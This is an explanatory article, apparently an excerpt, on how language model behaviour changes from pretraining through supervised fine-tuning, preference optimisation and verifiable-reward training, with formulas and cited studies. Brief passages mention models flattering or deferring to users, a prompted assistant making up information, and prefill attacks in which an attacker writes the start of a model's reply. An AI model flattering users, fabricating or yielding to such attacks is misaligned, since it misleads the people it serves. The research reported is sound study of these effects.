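# How language model behaviour changes from pretraining to instruction following to aligned responses

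## What are the stages of training, and what does each one optimise?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The first and largest part of training, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives rather than acting as an assistant. Developers then put the base model through several shorter rounds of training, together called post-training, to produce a model that answers questions, follows instructions, refuses some requests and keeps to a recognisable manner. Researchers who study these changes want to know which stage produces which trait. If a model flatters its users, for instance, the habit might come from the web text used in pretraining, from the example answers it later learned to imitate, or from the training on people's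 preferences that followed.

Every stage of training makes many small adjustments to the model's internal numbers to improve a score. The stages differ in the text they use and in what their scores measure and leave out.

### Tokens, probabilities and checkpoints

Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens to Agents*, puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them complete words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the probability distribution over next tokens. After "The capital of France is", a good model gives "Paris" most of the probability and spreads the rest over all the other tokens. To produce text, software draws one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. Multiplying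 the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response, which all the post-training objectives use.

The model's internal numbers are called parameters, or weights, and there are billions of them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. A researcher can give the same prompt to two checkpoints from the same run and see what the training between them changed.

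### Pretraining and mid-training

In pretraining the model runs over an enormous body of text and predicts, at every position, the token that comes next. Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

where θ stands for all the parameters, xₜ for the token at position t, and p for the probability that the model gave to that token on the strength of the tokens before it. The sum runs over every position in the data. A position where the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

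*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, code and other sources. The models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with its weights. Pretraining the version with 32 billion parameters took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, while all of its post-training took about nine days.

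The pretraining loss does not measure truth, usefulness or politeness. It also does not distinguish a question that someone wants answered from one that happens to open a web page. *How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page from the University of New Mexico, shows how Ministral-3-8B Base, an 8-billion-parameter base model from the French company Mistral AI, continued the prompt "List three causes of World War I." The output names no cause of the war. It first attributes the question to a numbered user on a date in November 2013, continues with "Answers 1" and "Add Yours", and then attributes an answer to a second user five minutes later. The model had continued the prompt as if it were part of a page on a homework-help site. This is acceptable by the standard of the loss, because such prompts do appear on those sites, followed by lines like these.

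Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, a shorter run that keeps the same loss but uses a smaller, more selective mix of text. The OLMo 3 mid-training mix has 100 billion tokens. Based on the composition published by Ettinger and colleagues, about 6 per cent of it is instruction data (requests with responses) and about 8 per cent is thinking traces (step-by-step working that other models wrote before answering). The rest is mostly mathematics, code, question-and-answer text and filtered web pages. They also compared two runs of equal length on an intermediate version of the mix, one with instruction data and thinking traces and one without. With them, the average score on their tests of base models rose from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

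A side experiment shows how quickly a base model picks up the form of such data. When Ettinger and colleagues left in the special markers that separate chat turns, the model began to emit the markers itself. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring software couldn't parse its answers. They replaced the markers with blank lines between messages.

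A recent base model may have been trained on millions of requests paired with answers before post-training begins, so its ability to answer a question is weak evidence that it learned to do so from ordinary text. For the same reason, comparing the base model with the next checkpoint may understate how much instruction data contributed overall.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Most recipes start post-training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce written responses to example prompts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the loss as

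L(θ) = − E[ log π(y | x) ]

where x is a prompt, y its written response, E an average over the training examples, and π(y | x) the probability that the model assigns to the whole response given the prompt. (The letter π comes from reinforcement learning, where it denotes a policy, a rule for choosing actions.) Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, the logarithm turns into a sum over tokens. This is the pretraining loss again, on different text, counting only the response. A training example for the war prompt might pair it with a short list: the alliance system, militarism, nationalism. After enough examples of that shape, a list becomes a far likelier continuation than a forum page.

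*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024), an openly documented post-training recipe also from the Allen Institute, used 939,344 prompts for SFT. The reasoning version of OLMo 3 used about 2.27 million examples. Other models wrote a large share of the demonstrations in both recipes, although introductory accounts, such as the University of New Mexico's, describe human annotators writing them. GPT-4o produced many of the mathematics solutions for Tülu 3, and QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 supplied much of the reasoning for OLMo 3. A model trained on such data partly learns the habits of another company's finished assistant.

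SFT treats every response in its data as correct. The loss doesn't account for one acceptable response being better than another, or for a wrong date being a worse substitution than a synonym. Developers also choose how much each example counts. Lambert and colleagues counted every token equally, so a 1,000-token answer influences the model's weights about ten times as much as a 100-token answer.

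### Preference optimisation with a reward model

Preference optimisation trains the model on comparisons between responses, which SFT lacks. Each training example contains a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. For the war prompt, the pair might be two correct lists, one of which explains each cause in a sentence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that OpenAI's InstructGPT made standard in 2022, people choose the preferred response. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues instead collected four responses per prompt from a pool of models and had GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest average rating as the preferred one and a random lower-rated response as the rejected one. The preference data for the 8-billion-parameter model contained 271,409 pairs.

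RLHF first fits a reward model, a separate network that outputs a single score r(x, y) for a response. Training maximises the average of

log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, here the probability that a rater prefers y⁺. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Only the difference enters the formula. Add 10 to the score of every response to a prompt and nothing changes, so the reward model has no standard for a response that is good enough. It also inherits the raters' mistakes. If they tend to prefer a confident error to a hedged truth, the error gets the higher score.

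The second step trains the language model to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The average is now over responses that the model generates. π₀ is the reference model, a frozen copy from the start of the stage, usually the SFT checkpoint. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) generates a batch of responses, scores them, adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring ones more likely, and repeats.

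### Why reward training reweights existing responses

For a single prompt this objective has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a little algebra the objective becomes β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The model has no influence on the first term. The second can never be positive, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*. The optimum is therefore the reference probability of each response times exp(reward/β), rescaled.

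Take invented numbers for three responses to the war prompt, with β = 0.5:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward/β) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bare list of causes | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | about 0.27 |
| A list with explanations | 0.25 | 1 | 1.847 | about 0.72 |
| A list with a wrong cause | 0.05 | −1 | 0.007 | about 0.003 |

The explained list becomes more likely than the bare one, and the wrong list's probability falls almost to zero. The bare list keeps more than a quarter of the probability although its reward is lower. Always giving the explained list would earn the full reward of 1 but incur a penalty of 0.69, for a net score of 0.31, which is lower than the 0.47 for the mixture in the last column. The result depends heavily on β. At β = 5 the three probabilities would barely move, to about 0.67, 0.29 and 0.04, and at β = 0.1 the explained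 list would get nearly all the probability.

In this ideal picture, training multiplies the probabilities of responses that the reference model could already produce, so a response with probability zero stays at zero. The change can still be large, because language models hardly ever assign a probability of exactly zero, and a large enough reward can make a very rare response much more likely. At β = 0.5, a response that starts out a million times less likely than its rival becomes equally likely once its reward is higher by about 6.9. Whether this brings out an old behaviour or creates a new one is partly a matter of definition.

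Real training only approaches this optimum. It uses a limited number of sampled responses, and a response that is never sampled earns no reward, whatever reward the formula would assign it. All prompts also share one set of weights, so an adjustment made for one prompt changes the answers to others. And training ends when the developer stops it.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same solution in reverse. Solving the formula for the reward gives, as Bhatia and colleagues write it, r(x, y) = β log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + β log Z(x). Put this into the reward model's objective, and Z(x) drops out, because both responses answer the same prompt. What remains is a quantity to maximise directly on the pairs, on average:

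log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] )

DPO does not require a separate reward model or generating responses during training. A developer needs only the preference pairs, the model and its frozen copy, which is why DPO is common in open recipes. Lambert and colleagues used a variant that divides each of the two terms by the length of its response, to counter the bias towards long answers found in both people and models.

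DPO increases the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. The objective can therefore improve even when both responses lose probability, as long as the rejected one loses more, and it does not specify where the lost probability goes. Ettinger and colleagues used this dependence on contrast to train OLMo 3. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made their model worse, but the same kind of text helped when they paired it with even weaker responses and trained on the difference. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but in practice they may produce different models. Bhatia and colleagues, for example, got different results from different preference algorithms on identical data.

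### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The prompts are ones whose answers can be checked this way, such as mathematics problems with a known result. Training maximises the average of v(x, y) over the model's own responses, where v is a fixed positive number if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. Lambert and colleagues introduced the stage under this name and applied it to mathematics and to what they call precise instruction following, which covers requests like "your answer should contain exactly 3 paragraphs". OLMo 3 extends reinforcement learning to code and to general chat, where not every prompt has a checkable answer.

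For the war prompt, a program could count the items in the list but could not tell whether they caused the war. The objective doesn't account for anything the check ignores, such as tone, clarity, and whether sound reasoning led to the right result. Where a recipe keeps the KL penalty, the reweighting formula still applies and multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor. In the ideal case, RLVR therefore shifts probability from failing to passing responses without changing the proportions among the passing ones. The effect of actual runs on behaviour has to be measured.

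### From base model to assistant, and the models that show the steps between

The University of New Mexico's fellows also ran their four prompts through Ministral-3-8B Instruct, the finished assistant from the same family. It replied directly to the user instead of producing forum pages, and added unrequested headers, bold type and numbered lists. The fellows attribute this style to demonstrations and preference ratings. That is plausible, but comparing two checkpoints cannot show which of the two was responsible. The prompt format also differed, because the assistant received each prompt inside its chat format and the base model received the bare text. To avoid this problem, *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions on the same plain prompt, and marked comparisons across formats as confounded.

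To separate the stages, researchers need a checkpoint after each one. The largest companies rarely publish these, so most of the evidence comes from a few open model families, mainly with 3 to 70 billion parameters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' own report on the OLMo 2 family, gives test results for each stage, and *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the family's released checkpoints by name.

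| Family | Developer | Parameters | Stages after the base model | Documented in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Allen Institute for AI | 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion | SFT, DPO, RLVR | *2 OLMo 2 Furious*; *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | 7 and 32 billion | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning, in separate Think and Instruct lines; also RL-Zero | Ettinger and colleagues |
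| Tülu 3 | Allen Institute for AI, on Meta's Llama 3.1 | 8, 70 and 405 billion | SFT, DPO, RLVR | Lambert and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | 8 billion | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO, a final alignment stage | Laubrock |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 3 billion | SFT, DPO | Ettinger and colleagues |

This section lists the stages in a common order, but not every model follows it. Apertus places reinforcement learning before DPO, and SmolLM3 has no reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 RL-Zero omits SFT and applies RLVR directly to the base model, which helps separate the effect of the reward from that of the demonstrations. Three of the five families come from one institute and share methods and data, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated developers.

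Stage labels can also mislead. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares 21 checkpoints from seven lineages under the headings Base, SFT and Aligned. The Aligned checkpoint is a DPO model for OLMo 3 but a reinforcement learning model for DeepSeekMath. Choosing the Base checkpoint for InternLM2 required care, because the developers had given one of the two published candidates additional pretraining and had built the SFT model on the other. Some published checkpoints do not come from a single training run. The SFT checkpoint of OLMo 3 Think, for example, is a weighted average of two runs with different learning rates.

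Chance also affects the scores. When Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, the average test score ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. They kept the best run. DPO then raised the score to 76.2, a gain larger than the spread between seeds, and RLVR left it unchanged.

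## What does a base model do when it is given a prompt?

A base model's continuation of a question depends on the kind of document the prompt resembles. The model may write an answer, a second question, or the profile of the forum user who posted the first one. A few extra lines of context are often enough to change which of these it writes.

### How a prompt narrows down the document

An ideal predictor would consider every kind of document d that might contain the prompt x, and average over them:

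p(y | x) = Σ_d p(d | x) · p(y | x, d)

Here y is a continuation and p(d | x) is the probability that a text beginning with x belongs to a document of kind d. A language model doesn't compute this sum explicitly, but its pretraining loss is lowest when its predictions match it. The following example uses invented numbers for the prompt "List three causes of World War I", first alone and then after two similar requests with their answers.

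| Kind of document | Probability, prompt alone | Probability, below two answered requests | Chance that an answer comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worksheet of exercises | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Forum page | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Requests with answers | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The overall chance of an answer is about 0.31 with the bare prompt and about 0.91 with the two examples above it. The weights are the same in both cases, so whatever the model has stored about the war is also the same.

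A base model's output also depends on how the software samples tokens. The University of New Mexico fellows ran each of their prompts three times at a temperature of 0.1. Temperature T raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so at 0.1 a token with probability 0.5 becomes about nine times as likely as one with probability 0.4. At this setting the base model looped through variations on one question or phrase. The fellows explain that at low temperature the most likely next token keeps extending the existing pattern, and that the model has had no training in when to stop. The loops therefore come partly from the sampling, and a higher temperature would probably have produced fewer.

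### Examples in the prompt

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) turned this dependence on context into a general method, using GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. In few-shot prompting, the user places solved examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, above the new case, and the model continues the series without any change to its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with several.

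The examples contain no answers to the new questions, so the gain presumably comes from making the task clearer. Brown and colleagues note that an instruction alone can be "unfairly hard" even for people. For example, someone told to make a table of world records for the 200-metre dash would not know which columns to include. They also found that the advantage of examples over an instruction alone often grew with model size.

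In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested which aspects of the examples in a prompt improve performance. They replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that a favourable film review might be labelled "negative". Across 12 models, including GPT-3, this barely reduced performance on classification and multiple-choice tasks. The examples helped mainly by showing which labels were possible, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out the answer. On such tasks, few-shot prompting seems mostly to identify a task that the model can already do.

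### A prompt that produces an assistant

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the same technique to make base models at Anthropic act as a general assistant. Before the user's first message, they placed fourteen invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The model wrote the next assistant turn as it would continue any transcript. Two of the researchers had written the conversations without much design, before any of the tests existed.

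The models ranged from about 10 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers wrote about 200 test items, each pairing a better response with a worse one, and the prompt made the models favour the better response more often. Harmlessness scores also rose, although none of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant declining a harmful request. The models also produced less toxic text, as measured by an automated detector, and on toxic prompts the reduction grew with model size. The prompt lowered small models' scores on programming tests but raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

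This assistant still made up information when people questioned it. Askell and colleagues warned that a prompt may produce only an imitation of an honest speaker, which might falsely imply, for instance, that it can book a flight.

They also trained the effect of the prompt into the weights, a procedure they call context distillation. The loss is

L(θ) = KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

where C is the prompt, X is text from a large corpus, p₀ is the original model and p_θ the one in training. The new model learns to predict without the prompt what the original predicted with it. Simply fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations would do something else, as a toy case shows. A model that receives the numbers 1 to 63 as a prompt expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list does not expect a new text to begin with 64, because the training has only made such lists more likely. On many of the tests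 the distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones, though human raters preferred the prompted version about 53 per cent of the time.

A long prompt can give a base model part of an assistant's manner without any post-training, so claims about what post-training contributes need to account for the prompt's effect.

### Why predicting text involves modelling people

Harmlessness rose even though the prompt did not demonstrate it. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) suggests an explanation. People's beliefs and aims shape what they write, so a model can predict text better if it estimates what sort of person is writing. Suppose a text has begun to give evidence that rutabagas are sentient. The belief is false and rare in the training data, but to predict the next sentence well, the model must estimate what else someone who held it would believe. By the same reasoning,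 an assistant that is considerate in fourteen conversations probably would not help with a crime.

Andreas illustrated the idea with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, a third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles had one author and listed ten propositions that author believed, with no label for the author's type. Andreas trained a small network to predict these articles and then used it to generate new ones. About 31 per cent of the new articles fitted an A author, 33 per cent a B author, and 36 per cent only an author who believed everything, close to the true share of one third each.

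The network also encoded the type of author. A linear classifier identified the type for 98 per cent of new articles from the network's state at the fifth token. This is about the best possible result if each token is one proposition and the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, because an author who believes everything will write five propositions from the same set one time in sixteen and look like a partisan. Setting the network's initial state to the average for A articles made it write A-type text 89 per cent of the time. The network's articles contradicted one another, so it had no consistent beliefs as a whole, but it could keep to one author's beliefs within an article.

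Real text is messier, and the evidence from it is less tidy. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the ratings, reduced to good or bad, with 92 per cent accuracy. Forcing the unit to an extreme value made the generated reviews positive or negative. Andreas also gives short stories in which a model distinguishes what different characters know, but these provide little evidence about base models because they come from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 from OpenAI's InstructGPT work.

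*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the story it completed, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a vice-president's job, not knowing that he has been pursuing the same job for months. David has to choose between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story sensibly, the model has to keep track of what Linda doesn't know and what David wants. This one selected sample shows that the base model can do this, but not how reliably. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one such character, the Assistant, a claim discussed in a later section.

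### Generalisation that shifts during pretraining

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-Training*, found large reversals in how well models make such inferences during pretraining, rather than steady improvement. They tested successive pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) with prompts that a model can continue either by following a shallow pattern or by working out the task, the facts or the person described.

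| Test | Example | Shallow continuation | Continuation counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped answer | Film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative" swapped | The usual label | The swapped label |
| Repetitive answer | Algebra problems whose answers all happen to be 83 | 83 | The solution of the new problem |
| Successive answer | Sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 and so on | The next number | The result of the new sum |
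| Truthy answer | Obvious truths and falsehoods, then a surprising truth | "False" | "True" |
| Intuitive answer | A bat and ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball | $0.10 for the ball | $0.05 |
| Multi-hop persona | 90 to 102 facts about an unnamed historical figure | Disconnected facts | The name, then further facts about the person |

The most abrupt change was in the sums whose answers count upwards. OLMo 3 32B got 81 per cent right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0 per cent after 2.19 trillion and 81.7 per cent after 2.21 trillion. In the persona test, the same model named Hitler from the facts about 90 per cent of the time from 2 trillion tokens onwards. Its accuracy on further questions, such as the name of his doctor, swung between 20 and 95 per cent at neighbouring checkpoints, but its scores on ten ordinary datasets, covering sentiment, topics, mathematics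 and general knowledge, stayed stable.

Wen and colleagues tested several mundane explanations for the swings. Every result is an average over four random seeds. In all but the persona test, they compared the probabilities of set answers, so badly formatted answers cannot explain the swings in those tests. One more training step barely changed the results, so the behaviour is stable over short stretches of training. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints only reduced the swings. Larger models gave the answer counted as correct more often, but they also alternated, typically on harder tasks.

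In some of the tests, the shallow continuation is not as clearly an error as Wen and colleagues' terms for the two behaviours, "parrot" and "intelligence", suggest. When a prompt contains 32 sums whose answers are both correct and in counting order, the model could continue by adding correctly or by counting, and the pretraining loss does not settle which it should do. The rule the model follows changes between checkpoints. The flipped-label tests also qualify Min and colleagues' result. Random labels give a model no alternative rule to learn, so it can fall back on the usual one, but when the labels are consistently swapped, the larger models often adopt the swapped rule, though not at every checkpoint.

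Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow mechanisms compete for limited capacity inside the network, and that the most recent training data determines which one prevails. In a small trial, they continued pretraining on data chosen to favour one rule or the other, and the model's behaviour settled in the direction the data favoured. They ran this trial on only one test and one model, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

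The choice of checkpoint also affected the results of later training. Wen and colleagues compared two OLMo 3 32B checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that had done consistently well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that had done consistently badly. After the same fine-tuning on mathematics, the first scored 36.3 per cent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8 per cent. After general post-training, the first resisted 53 per cent of attacks in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's response, and the second resisted 21 per cent. These two checkpoints were extremes, so typical neighbouring checkpoints probably differ less. Wen and colleagues left mid-training checkpoints out of their main tests, and it is not known how much the released base models, which come after mid-training, still alternate.

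### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

A base model from 2025 or 2026 is also a less faithful mimic of human writing than GPT-3 was. One reason is the instruction data in mid-training, the stage in which OLMo 3 also becomes more inclined to defer to users. Another is that people have posted many chatbot conversations online since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Crawlers can collect these conversations, though it is uncertain how many survive filtering. Either way, a bare question now also resembles the start of a chat with an AI.

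Some base models answer bare questions. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with no chat format. GPT-4o-mini classified each response as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text, regardless of quality. The three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family attempted an answer every time, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions. DeepSeek-V3-Base attempted answers least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when the prompt introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant.

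Liu and colleagues point out that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5-Math, the mathematics branch of the family, included question-and-answer pairs from chat models. They suspect, but could not confirm, that its developers joined each question to its answer as a single text, which would make this part of pretraining very close to SFT. The test does not show that Qwen2.5 would respond in the same way to a request for advice, because it contains only mathematics problems, taken from a public training set that the models may have seen before. Not all recent base models behave this way. Ministral-3-8B Base, released in December 2025, answered the request about the war with a forum page.

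Training a model without chatbot text is one way to find out what that text contributes. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a base model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a twin on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's model list, includes this twin for controlled comparisons.

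Models trained only on pre-1931 text could still learn some things from examples in the prompt. Given Python functions as examples, they solved a few programming problems at least once in 100 attempts. One of these models, talkie, was given a function that shifts each letter of a message forward by five places, and it wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. All the correct programs were single lines or small changes to an example. Models trained on web pages, which include code, did far better.

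Some later documents got past the filters, and the 13-billion-parameter model has some knowledge of the United Nations and the division of Germany. The chat version is an even less clean test of a model without modern text. Its first instruction data came from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its responses during preference optimisation, and a last round of SFT used conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. A smaller version trained this way answered in numbered lists like those on a modern website. Levine and colleagues do not report how often the base model answers a bare question compared with its twin, a comparison that would most directly measure what modern text adds.

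### The problem of fair comparison

These differences make it hard to say what a base model would have done before post-training. Liu and colleagues measured how much the prompt alone can change a score. They gave two Qwen2.5-Math base models five sets of mathematics problems in four formats and averaged the percentages of correct answers.

| Prompt format | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
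|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Conversation format from DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's chat format | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

The larger model's score ranges from 0 to 38.2 with the same weights. If a post-trained version scored 40, a researcher could report a gain of 40 points or of less than 2, depending on the format used for the base model.

No prompt format is neutral between a base model and a chat model. Giving both models plain text, as Laubrock did, keeps the input constant but takes the chat model outside the format of its post-training. Giving each model the format it was trained on means that both the model and the input differ. Sometimes the base model cannot be included at all. When Askell and colleagues had people compare their models in conversation, they left out those with no example dialogue, because such models would probably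 not have kept to the dialogue format or stopped at the end of a turn. Their human ratings therefore compare different kinds of prompted model, with no unprompted baseline.

Researchers often discard incoherent outputs from base models, which can bias the results. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are usable, and most of those happen to resemble an assistant's reply. The base model will look much more like a chat model in those 40 outputs than it does across all 100.

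Reading probabilities avoids the need to generate text. The researcher supplies the candidate answers, as Wen and colleagues did, and checks which one the model finds more likely. A rambling model then gets a score like any other. The candidates still need a fair measure, because longer responses usually have lower probabilities. Askell and colleagues used

log[ P(a | q) / P(a) ]

where P(a | q) is the probability of answer a after question q, and P(a) its probability without the question. Say that "Yes" has probability 0.1 after the question and 0.05 without it, while a long explanation has 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹². The raw probabilities favour "Yes" by a wide margin. The ratio favours the explanation, which the question has made a thousand times more likely, against twice as likely for "Yes". Askell and colleagues report that the choice of measure made a significant difference to their results.

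Probabilities still depend on the format of the prompt, and they cover only the answers the researcher thought of. A chat model that normally opens with a polite sentence might give "True" a probability of 0.0003 and "False" 0.0001. The test would record a three-to-one preference for "True", even though the two answers together have only 0.04 per cent of the probability. A difference between two checkpoints is more convincing when it appears in several prompt formats and in free responses as well as probabilities.

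## How much training does it take to make a model follow instructions?

A suitable prompt can make a base model act as an assistant, but only while the prompt is present. Supervised fine-tuning makes this behaviour the default. A thousand examples can be enough to make a model respond in the manner of an assistant, and some methods partly achieve this without showing the model any instructions. Accuracy on mathematics and similar tasks keeps improving with far more than a thousand examples.

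### Training on many tasks

In 2021, researchers at Google introduced FLAN in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets, covering tasks such as translation and question answering, as plain instructions with responses, and fine-tuned a 137-billion-parameter model on them. To test whether the training carried over to new types of task, they left out all datasets of one type, trained on the rest, and then gave the model instructions of the missing type. It followed them better than the base model did. T0, a smaller model from an academic collaboration led by Hugging Face, showed similar transfer that year. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026) summarizes this work as showing that instruction-tuned models do well on tasks absent from their training and sometimes match or beat larger models without the tuning.

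FLAN and T0 used tasks that researchers had collected for testing language software. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI used the kind of requests its customers sent. Contractors wrote responses to some of them for the SFT stage, which used about 13,000 prompts. They also ranked the model's outputs on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning used about 31,000 more. Raters preferred the responses of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model had been through both SFT and RLHF, so this comparison does not show what SFT achieves alone, or that the smaller model knew more.

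### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked how small the SFT dataset could be. They fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data. They took 400 questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit and 50 examples from a research collection, and wrote the remaining 200 themselves. The prompts varied, but the responses all had the tone of a helpful assistant.

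Crowd workers then compared the model, also called LIMA, with five others on 300 new prompts. They judged its response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, Claude's in 46 per cent, Google Bard's in 58 per cent and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. LIMA also did better than a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of LIMA's responses and judged that 44 met the request and 25 were excellent.

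"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining" and that later training teaches it which format to use with users. Further experiments seemed consistent with this. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to sixteen times as many Stack Exchange examples did not improve ChatGPT's ratings of its responses, whereas filtering the examples for quality and style raised the ratings by half a point on a six-point scale. Adding 30 conversations to LIMA's training data raised the share of excellent turns in live dialogue from 45.2 to 76.1 per cent.

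The hypothesis combines three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Little data is enough.
- Fine-tuning adds no new knowledge or ability.
- The change to the model is shallow, mostly a matter of style and format.

The number of training examples does not show whether a model learned new facts or only changed its style. LIMA directly supports only the claim about how much data is needed, and only for open-ended requests where raters choose the response they prefer. The 43 per cent figure includes ties, and raters generally favoured GPT-4.

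### Which tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence that the change is shallow. They gave a query to a tuned model and recorded its response, taking the most likely token each time. Then, for each token in the response, they gave the base model the query and the tuned model's preceding tokens, and checked how highly the base model ranked that token.

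Across 1,000 queries, 77.7 per cent of the tokens in Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses were also the base model's most likely next token, and 92.2 per cent were among its three most likely. The rest were mostly words that set a tone or structure, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "sorry". In a response about dogs, the two models' predictions matched on most of the informative words, including the answer, "Chihuahua". The predictions differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, whose tuned versions were trained with SFT but not RLHF.

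This method favours agreement, because the base model always continues from words that the tuned model has already written. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model is likely to predict an answer, but if it generated the first token itself, it might begin a forum page. Even so, a disagreement rate of 22.3 per cent comes to about 45 tokens in a 200-token response. A small number of changes can also be hard to find. A weak chess program may choose the same move as a strong one 95 per cent of the time, and the other 5 per cent may contain most of what the strong program has learned about chess. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison and reports experiments relevant to how simple the changes are.

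### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

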